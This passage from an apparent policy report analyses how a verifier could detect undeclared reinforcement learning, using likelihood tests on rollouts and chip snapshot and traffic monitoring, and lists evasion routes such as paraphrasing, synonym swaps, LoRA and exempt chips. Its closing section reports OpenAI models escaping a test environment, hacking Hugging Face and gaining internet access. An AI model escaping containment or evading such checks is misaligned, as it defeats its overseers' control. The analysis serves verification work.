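Reinforcement learning could produce such a combination by accident. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning often makes a policy's entropy collapse, so text from a later, more confident version might average close to zero under an earlier checkpoint. A prover could also mix text that is too predictable with text that is too surprising.

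An average near zero is therefore consistent with the model having written the text but does not prove it. Mudireddy and colleagues say they have not considered whether the converse of their result is true, and Radvand and colleagues exclude by assumption other sources that would give such an average. The verifier can make a coincidence less likely by checking other averages that the model predicts, such as how often tokens with a probability of about 20 per cent occur. In the example, the verifier would expect 63 in a quarter of the answers and find none.

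### Dating a text by comparing checkpoints

If checkpoint i generated a text y, its advantage over another checkpoint j is on average

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_i}[\log \pi_i(y) - \log \pi_j(y)] = D(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_j) \ge 0$$

On average, a text is most likely under the checkpoint that generated it. A verifier can therefore estimate when the prover generated a text by computing its likelihood under a series of checkpoints and choosing the checkpoint where it is highest.

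A single short text may still be more likely under the wrong checkpoint. If version 1 answers 56 half the time and version 2 does so 60 per cent of the time, every 56 is more likely under version 2, even when version 1 wrote it. The verifier therefore needs many answers, including the 54s. The log-likelihood of version 1's own answers is higher under version 1 by only 0.02 nats per answer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so it takes about 890 answers for the difference to reach three standard errors.

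For two similar checkpoints that differ by D nats per token, the variance of the log-probability ratio is about 2D. Three standard errors therefore take about

$$N \approx \frac{18}{D}$$

tokens. Suppose one update changes the policy by 0.00001 nats per token. Telling neighbouring checkpoints apart would take 1.8 million tokens. If the updates all push in roughly the same direction, D grows with the square of the distance, and checkpoints ten updates apart would need only 18,000 tokens. A single rollout of 10,000 tokens could be dated to within about 13 updates. A batch of 512 such rollouts has 5.1 million tokens, enough to identify the exact version, but in a shuffled dataset the verifier does not know which rollouts belong together.

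A better statistic would not remove this limit. Radvand and colleagues show that, for independently drawn tokens, the false positive and false negative rates of any test add up to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-ND}$. For 10,000 tokens and neighbouring checkpoints as above, this lower bound is 45 per cent. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) had already found that KL divergence determines how fast errors can fall when distinguishing a model's text from authentic text.

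Successfully dating training text to an intermediate checkpoint would be strong evidence that the model wrote it, because ordinary web data can contain text from a developer's released models but not from a checkpoint that nobody outside the company has used. The test takes a moderate amount of compute. Scoring 1 per cent of the training text under ten checkpoints takes about 3 per cent of the training compute.

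### Why the checkpoint must come before the training step

Both statistics assume that the model has not yet been trained on the text. Suppose the policy answers 56 half the time, and the prover keeps only the correct answers and trains on them with a learning rate of 1. The probability of 56 rises to 62 per cent, and each stored 56 becomes 0.22 nats more likely than it was under the policy that wrote it. A verifier who included the new checkpoint would attribute the answers to a later policy than the one that wrote them. The surprisal test would also fail, because training on a text pushes its surprisal below the expected value under the model, as with the novels that Llama had memorised.

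The verifier should therefore use checkpoints from before the text first appears in a batch. If the prover saved no checkpoint close enough to that point, the verifier can replay the missing steps from an earlier one.

This restriction creates another problem because ordinary training text also tends to become more likely as training proceeds. Among the earlier checkpoints, the most recent will often fit such text best, just as it would fit a fresh rollout best. To tell the two apart, the verifier also needs the surprisal test, which ordinary text should usually fail. Comparing checkpoints is more useful for detecting stale rollouts, which fit an older checkpoint better than the latest one.

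Filtering by reward also distorts both tests, because the kept rollouts are no longer a random sample from the policy. The effect on the surprisal test is small for long rollouts. Even if a filter kept the less surprising half of a set of 10,000-token rollouts, their average surprisal would fall by only about 0.008 nats per token. Dating is more sensitive, because keeping half of the rollouts changes their distribution by 0.69 nats per rollout, while one update in the example above changes it by 0.1. If training moves the policy towards the kept rollouts, they could appear to have been written a few updates later than they were.

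### Why the memorisation test fails on rollouts

The memorisation test of Choi and colleagues looks for a fall in the loss on an example during the segment that supposedly contained it. In reinforcement learning the loss need not fall, because the effect of a rollout y on its own log-probability is roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(y) \approx \frac{\eta A}{B}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big\|^2$$

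where η is the learning rate, A the advantage and B the number of rollouts in the batch. The approximation assumes plain gradient descent and ignores the other rollouts. The squared length of the gradient can't be negative, so the direction of the change depends on the advantage alone.

The earlier update, with two answers of 56 and two of 54, raised the probability of 56 from 50 to 62 per cent. The log-probability of each 56 rose by 0.22 and that of each 54 fell by 0.28. The prover trained on all four answers, but under the memorisation test only the 56s would look learned, and the 54s would look less familiar than before.

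The bound on omitted data fails in the same way. The verifier computes it by dividing the share of declared examples that fall in the lowest tenth of the held-out scores by 0.1. If half of the rollouts in a segment have negative advantages and all of those fall in the lowest tenth, the bound is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the verifier can conclude only that the prover left out at most 500 per cent of the segment.

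The likelihood of a rollout with zero advantage changes only through the influence of other rollouts, so the rollout looks much like text that the prover never used. Experiments on prompts show a similar effect. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tried to identify which mathematics problems were used in training. It reports the AUC, which is the probability that a random training prompt scores higher than a random prompt not used in training. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

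| Prompts | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model always solved them, before and after training | 0.49–0.55 |
| The model never solved them, before or after training | 0.53–0.69 |
| All others | 0.77–0.94 |

Prompts in the first two groups would usually have given every rollout the same reward, and hence no advantage.

If the prover has declared the advantages, the verifier can fix the memorisation test by checking whether rollouts with positive advantages became more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. These changes may be small, though, because reinforcement learning uses low learning rates.

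If the prover stores only the successful rollouts and trains on them as ordinary text, the original test works again. But it shows only that the model learned from the text, and it would show the same for a model trained on a textbook.

### Hard cases

The table gives the average surprisal minus entropy in five situations where the model wrote all or most of the text, or could have. The values are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured. For comparison, the standard error for 10,000 tokens in the earlier example was 0.01.

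| Situation | Assumption | Average, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| The prover sampled at a temperature of 1.05 and the verifier scores at 1 | Spread of 1 nat | +0.05 |
| The sampler left out unlikely tokens | They had 5% of the probability and an average surprisal of 8 nats; the entropy was 1 nat | −0.37 |
| Someone replaced 2% of the tokens | Each replacement is 6 nats too surprising | +0.12 |
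| Tool output makes up 30% of the text | It is 0.5 nats per token too surprising | +0.15 |
| Every token is the model's first choice | The model gives it 99% and one alternative 1% | −0.05 |

A small change in sampling temperature produces the same gap that text from another source might. If the verifier knows the temperature, it can apply it to the scores, and the average returns to zero. If it doesn't, it could search for a temperature that makes the average zero, but many texts from other sources would also pass at some temperature. Truncated sampling has a similar remedy. When Mudireddy and colleagues sampled only from the 100 most likely tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, the average still converged. A token outside the permitted set would rule out the declared sampler, unless numerical noise at the cut-off explains it.

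A sibling model, which starts from the same checkpoint but receives slightly different training, as in an undeclared run, is harder to exclude. The test statistic for its text may average close to zero under the declared checkpoints, and one of those checkpoints will still be the best fit. Radvand and colleagues tested attribution among Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen models, using continuations of 300 tokens. The false attribution rate never exceeded 2 per cent. The test missed at most 4 per cent of each model's texts, except for Llama 3, where it missed 14 per cent of the news texts and 10 per cent of the encyclopedia texts. They attribute this to the similarity between the two Llama models, and two checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run would presumably be far more alike.

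**Edits and paraphrases.** Replacing one token in 50 is enough to make a text fail the surprisal test, so a prover who expects the test can easily evade it. The verifier could limit the influence of extreme tokens or score short passages separately. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) scores sentences individually to find edits. If another model paraphrases the whole text, its word choices replace the policy's, so the text should fit the paraphrasing model, but the training data would still contain the solution that the policy found.

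Radvand and colleagues measured how edits affect detection on a large public collection of human and machine texts. They used a small Falcon model as the scorer because they had no access to the models that wrote the machine texts. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they detected 82.5 per cent of the unedited machine texts, 74.2 per cent after paraphrasing and 48.6 per cent after synonym swaps. When the sampler penalised repeated words, detection of sampled text from open chat models fell from 97.9 to 62.2 per cent. A verifier with the actual checkpoints would have an advantage, but these results do not show how much of the loss it would avoid.

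The verifier should score only the tokens that the policy wrote and keep the tool output as context. A prover who disguises rollouts as ordinary text will not supply the mask that separates the two, and may also remove the prompt. Without the prompt, the first tokens look less likely than they were when the policy wrote them, and later tokens will too if the prompt contained information that the answer never repeats.

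When answers are predictable, as in the last row of the table, 100 tokens give a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the gap itself. The verifier could not tell whether the model or a careful textbook author wrote such an answer. Proofs in a fixed format and standard code are likely to be this predictable. Because entropy tends to fall during reinforcement learning, late rollouts would also provide less evidence per token than early ones.

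### Evidence from related problems

Detectors of machine-written text have the most experimental support. Early methods such as DetectGPT (2023) compared a passage's probability with those of slightly reworded versions. Radvand and colleagues compared their surprisal test with DetectGPT on three models and three kinds of text (news, encyclopedia articles and stories). The surprisal test had an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00 in all nine combinations, while DetectGPT ranged from 0.55 to 0.99. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the surprisal test found at least 90 per cent of the machine texts in eight combinations and 72 per cent in the ninth, encyclopedia text by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Performance usually levelled off at passage lengths between 30 and 150 tokens.

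In those experiments, the alternative author was a person. In an audit, it would often be another version of the same model or a different model used to produce synthetic data, so the high scores are weak evidence that a verifier could recognise on-policy data.

Results from membership inference are less encouraging. Tao and colleagues found that existing detectors, which mostly look for text that training has made more likely, did little better than guessing on mathematics and logic problems used in reinforcement learning. Their own method asks the model for a solution and then a different one, and compares how the model's entropy varies over the course of each. Similar patterns suggest that training has narrowed the model to one way of solving the problem. They report that this method improves AUC by up to 30 per cent over the others.

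*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* applied likelihood tests to fresh answers from the trained model, which gave them a better chance, but their AUC was still only 0.50 to 0.65. A method that compared the model before and after training, using both its success rate and the change in its token probabilities, reached 0.71 to 0.84. With false alarms limited to one in a thousand, this method found 7 to 15 per cent of the training prompts. It typically erred by flagging easy prompts that the model had improved on without training on them.

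These membership tests identify prompts used in reinforcement learning. They need a list of candidate prompts, and they do not establish who wrote a stored training text. A developer could also contest a positive result with a forged log. For that reason, Kong and colleagues suggest that membership inference may be better suited to separating familiar from unusual data than to proving that a model trained on particular data.

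### An experiment on on-policy data

None of these studies gives a verifier the checkpoints and training data of a run and asks it to find the batches that the current policy wrote. A direct experiment could use an open model with a few billion parameters and save every version during a GRPO run. The researchers would then collect answers to the same prompts from several sources:

- the current version of the policy;
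- versions 1, 8 and 64 updates older;
- a sibling run with the same starting checkpoint and a different seed;
- an unrelated model;
- people.

They would keep only correct answers of similar length, so that the tests could not rely on mistakes or short texts. They would then mix the answers into ordinary training data, remove the labels, and have the verifier score each text under checkpoints saved before the text was first used. The main result would be the share of on-policy text that the verifier detects at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, for different amounts of text. The false-alarm rate should be measured on answers from the sibling and from older versions, as well as on human text.

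The same run would provide the KL divergence per token between successive versions. The calculations above use an assumed value for this divergence, which largely determines how precisely a rollout can be dated.

A second round should let the prover adapt. The prover could change the temperature, swap synonyms or have another model paraphrase the rollouts, and the researchers would measure how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning remains after each change. If paraphrased rollouts train the model almost as well as the originals, a prover could easily evade the tests, and a negative result would provide almost no evidence about whether the dataset contained rollouts.

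## Showing that a declared run happened versus showing that no other training did

Likelihood tests, like replay, work only on material the prover hands over. They cannot check a training run that the prover never mentions, and a ban on reinforcement learning would cover such runs too.

### Path, uniqueness and absence

A verifier may want to establish any of three claims. The *path* claim is that valid training steps lead from the declared initial weights to the final ones. For a reinforcement learning run, it also requires that the declared policy generated the rollouts. One sound transcript is enough to establish a path, although it cannot rule out differences within the tolerance or false steps that the spot checks miss.

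The *uniqueness* claim is that the prover could not have passed verification with a different account of how the same weights were trained. Replay cannot establish this, so the prover has to commit to its data and settings before the run. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts do not exist before the run, so the prover cannot commit to them. Instead, the verifier has to supply the sampling seeds, and the prover has to commit to each new checkpoint.

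The *absence* claim is that the prover did no other training of the forbidden kind. It covers every computer the prover used and every hour of the period, so no number of valid transcripts can prove it. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large runs voluntarily, but notes that this would not prove that they hadn't also trained undisclosed models.

### A clean transcript with reinforcement learning behind it

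Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 examples that it says people wrote. It commits to the examples beforehand and lets the verifier set their order. The transcript contains no rollouts and no rewards, and every segment replays bit for bit. Reinforcement learning could still be involved in at least three ways:

| Where the reinforcement learning took place | Why the transcript still passes | What would reveal it |
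|---|---|---|
| In the initial checkpoint | The transcript starts after it | A proof of the checkpoint's own history, back to random weights |
| In an unreported sibling model that wrote some of the examples | Replay does not depend on who wrote the text | A record of the sibling's training |
| In an unreported sibling that the developer deploys instead | The transcript is true but describes a model that nobody uses | A comparison of the deployed weights with the declared final weights |

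The developer might have carried out 400 steps of reinforcement learning the week before the declared run and reported the result as the initial checkpoint. Shavit describes a similar trick, in which a prover reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the previous one ended. He would require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed. If a run starts from an existing checkpoint instead, the hash at the end of each earlier stage has to match the hash at the start of the next, so hidden steps between two stages would cause a mismatch.

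A complete training history does not rule out the influence of reinforcement learning if an undisclosed sibling model wrote some of the training data. The declared model never underwent reinforcement learning, but it learned from solutions that the sibling found through reinforcement learning. A verifier cannot run the likelihood tests without the sibling's weights, and the developer has not disclosed that the sibling exists.

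### A promise that a run has no reinforcement learning phase

The promise that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let a developer make before training, that a run will contain no reinforcement learning phase, belongs to a list of claims in the initial commitment. The list can also set a maximum number of steps or a maximum amount of compute. For compute, the proofs carry a running total:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t), \qquad F(t) \le F_{\max}$$

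A developer that exceeded the maximum could no longer produce a valid proof. For reinforcement learning, the proofs check the structure of the committed training procedure.

The promise covers one run, from its committed initial weights to its last recorded step. All three cases in the table could satisfy it. It also guarantees little about a finished language model, because the design covers only pretraining, and developers usually apply reinforcement learning afterwards. A developer could truthfully attest that its pretraining contained no reinforcement learning, then train the resulting model with reinforcement learning.

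The network device in this design makes it harder to hide other work on the same cluster, but a training job small enough to fit on one server would send no gradients past it.

### Accounting for the remaining chip time

To show that no other training happened, the verifier needs evidence about machines as well as runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, the verifier checks that the prover produced its models and outputs as claimed, and that they have the required properties. For undeclared computing, it checks that the prover has accounted for all use of its known data centres, and that nobody is hiding other data centres or large collections of chips. A training transcript mainly helps the verifier check how the prover produced a model.

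*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how such accounting could work. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks it, for instance by rerunning some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The prover then has to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a violation.

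How much this proves depends on the size of the violation. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and the verifier accounts for 99 per cent of their time over two weeks. The remaining 1 per cent is 14,000 chip-days. Shavit projects that a trillion-parameter model would take about 1.5 million H100 chip-days, so a pretraining run of that size could not fit into the gap. But 14,000 chip-days equals 29 days of work by the 480 GPUs that trained the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3. Accounting accurate enough to exclude a huge pretraining run may therefore miss a substantial amount of reinforcement learning.

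The prover can also create spare time by working more efficiently than it admits. If it claims a job uses 40 per cent of the chips' arithmetic capacity but the job actually uses 44 per cent, the job finishes early and frees about 9 per cent of the declared time. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency, and the corresponding power use, as an open research problem.

Some of their other methods rely on people. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could expose a run that appears in no register. These methods need relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

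### Why rollouts can pass for inference

The register has to distinguish training from inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. The difficulty with reinforcement learning described here is a conclusion drawn from how the systems work, not a published result.

Chips do the same work when they generate a policy's rollouts as when they serve customers. In both cases they produce one token at a time without computing gradients, often with the same software. In the mathematics runs that He and colleagues measured, rollouts took 91 per cent of the time, so a monitor that labelled every chip-hour correctly would label 91 per cent of such a run as inference. If a hidden run of this kind used 14,000 chip-days, only about 1,260 of them would look like training.

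Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model distinguished training from inference using measurements such as power, memory use and temperature. Even a perfect version of this method would classify rollouts as inference.

Reading the text would not show whether it was part of a reinforcement learning run either. Rollouts often consist of many attempts at the same problem, followed by scoring, but so do evaluations of a finished model and some methods of producing synthetic data. The text becomes part of a reinforcement learning run when an optimizer uses it with its scores. That can happen weeks later in another building, and the experiments described earlier suggest that a model can still learn from old rollouts.

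Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network bandwidth especially promising for distinguishing the two kinds of work. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside, which would carry text but not the gradients of a training run spread over many groups.

This limit might not stop reinforcement learning. If each of the 128 chips generates 1,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token, the group sends out about 0.5 MB a second. In the live run by Miahi and Belilovsky, an update to a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 108 MB. Receiving one such update every six minutes would average 0.3 MB a second, less than the text the group sends out. A model of that size could also train entirely within the group, where connections are fast. The verifier could set a lower limit on incoming data, but it would have to leave room for customers'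 prompts and documents.

### Matching the weights on each chip to a transcript

Shavit's proposal avoids much of this difficulty because it identifies the weights in a chip's memory, whatever the chip is doing with them.

1. At random moments, firmware briefly stops the chip and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds. The prover stores the copy, and the firmware records its hash.
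2. For each hash, the prover reports a hashed transcript of the training that produced those weights.
3. The verifier inspects randomly chosen chips, reads their hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. The two sides replay parts of the matching transcripts on a small cluster that both trust. This shows whether the declared training leads to the weights found on the chip.

If the prover has no valid transcript for some weights, the verifier has evidence of an undeclared run. If all the transcripts are valid, the verifier can calculate properties such as the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning.

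The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in the violation. If m of the prover's C chips took part for T days, and each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the number of inspections needed to catch at least one with probability p is about

$$s = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1 - \frac{m}{C}\left(1 - e^{-fT}\right)\right)}$$

Here $1 - e^{-fT}$ is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot. Shavit's example uses one snapshot every ten days, a 30-day period and a 90 per cent chance of detection. A run the size of GPT-3's would occupy about 121 H100 chips for the month, and finding it among a prover's 100,000 chips would take around 2,000 inspections. By the same formula, finding a run a tenth as large would take about 20,000 inspections, covering a fifth of the chips.

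In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate rollouts also provide evidence, because they hold the current policy. Shavit suggests that a verifier could take snapshots of models used for inference and check them in a similar way. A chip that serves customers should hold an exact copy of a declared model, so the verifier can require an exact match. Even if a reinforcement learning step changes only 1 per cent of the 16-bit weights, their hash will almost certainly differ.

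A prover could try to evade this by using LoRA, which leaves the main weights unchanged, so the snapshot would have to include the added weights. Shavit acknowledges that the firmware may be unable to locate the weights in memory, and that no simple method distinguishes neural-network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the monitored ones. A prover could generate its rollouts with a declared model and train on an exempt chip.

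### Recording all the traffic

Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, proposes a system for agreements between rival states, neither of which trusts the other's chips. The system records what enters and leaves groups of servers, rather than what is in a chip's memory. Devices on the network cables hash all the traffic, and only the hashes leave the data centre. The prover keeps the traffic or the means to reproduce it.

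The verifier can later pick any of the hashes at random. The prover then supplies the corresponding data to at least three sets of computers in an isolated room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set reassembles the data, reruns the declared computation and checks the output against the rules. The computers release a verdict only if their results match.

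In principle, this covers every use of a model, whether or not the prover declared it. If a group of servers secretly ran a policy trained with reinforcement learning, the output should not match a replay with the declared weights. But an ordinary rollout from a declared model would match, so the verifier would also have to find out whether the text later entered training. Random sampling is badly suited to this, because a verifier that checks one in 1,000 outputs and one in 1,000 training inputs has only a one-in-a-million chance of seeing both copies of any given text.

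A training job that stays inside a group of servers is also hard to see from outside. Cankaya notes that monitoring training requires either larger groups, up to a whole cluster, or devices on the much faster internal connections. He also suggests filling a machine's memory with random data to erase anything hidden there, and comparing the machine's output with its capacity.

A failed match would not prove that the prover cheated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips silently corrupt data about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or between 100 and 1,000 times in a training run the size of Llama 3.1's. They warn that a prover could disguise deliberate changes as such errors. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, because treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy an agreement.

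Each proposal depends on conditions that do not yet hold:

| Proposal | Main assumptions | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The verifier knows who owns the chips, can detect tampering with them, and can recognise a false transcript | A 2023 design; many existing chips lack the necessary security features |
| Baker and colleagues | A violation takes thousands of chips and several months | Methods that rely on staff need little preparation; provers could probably evade the technical ones until research advances |
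| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Governments cooperate closely, and inspectors can enter data centres | Inspectors could start counting chips immediately; most other methods need years of research |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Training is exactly repeatable, and a zero-knowledge proof can cover backpropagation | About three years to a deployable proof of concept, by their estimate |
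| Cankaya | All communication crosses the monitored cables, guards protect the equipment, and computers can reproduce nearly all outgoing traffic | A working draft built around existing types of component; some essential devices still need development |

Shavit's method would also need new firmware and, for some chips, new hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing and installing custom verification chips would take six to ten years.

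### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, describes the pause less specifically, as covering "certain frontier training", including some for its model Astra.

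This statement is an absence claim limited to certain models, one purpose and two weeks. The rest of this section discusses how a verifier could have checked it, and does not imply that it was false.

A transcript could have shown that a particular run did not advance during the pause. OpenAI could have published a hash of the latest checkpoint when the pause began and resumed from that checkpoint two weeks later. A verifier could then have replayed the first steps after the pause to confirm that they started from those weights.

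But a developer could carry out the next steps during the pause and publish their hashes afterwards, because a hash shows that a checkpoint existed by a certain date but not when it was created. To prevent this, the verifier could supply a random number at the end of the pause and require the developer to derive its next sampling seeds from it. The developer could not have generated the rollouts that use those seeds before receiving the number.

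Even then, the transcript would cover only the declared run. The developer could have copied the checkpoint and trained the copy throughout the two weeks. A transcript also could not confirm that the largest planned runs were on hold, because a run that has not started has no transcript.

Monitoring the chips would have helped. Suppose the developer had 100,000 chips, all with Shavit's firmware, and secretly used 1,000 of them for reinforcement learning throughout the pause. This is 14,000 chip-days, the same as the 1 per cent gap in the earlier example. With one snapshot every ten days, the verifier would need to inspect about 305 chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from the hidden run. The developer would also have to provide transcripts for the smaller training runs the pause allowed, so the verifier could tell them from a violation.

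No transcript or snapshot would show whether the developer intended to deploy a model. For example, 500 steps of reinforcement learning could break the pause if the developer planned to release the model, but not if it was only for research. A statement that outsiders could check would list the affected checkpoints by hash and rule out any reinforcement learning starting from them, whatever its purpose.

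OpenAI later halted training again after an internal model gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September, but Singh's October Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates it to 2 September. Singh reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research later reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Their finding concerns whether models could escape and doesn't show whether training had stopped.

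A halt on both training and internal use would be easier to verify than a halt on training alone. The verifier would not have to distinguish rollouts from internal evaluations, because running a listed model on any internal machine would violate the halt. The verifier would still have to check that machines serving customers were not also generating rollouts.
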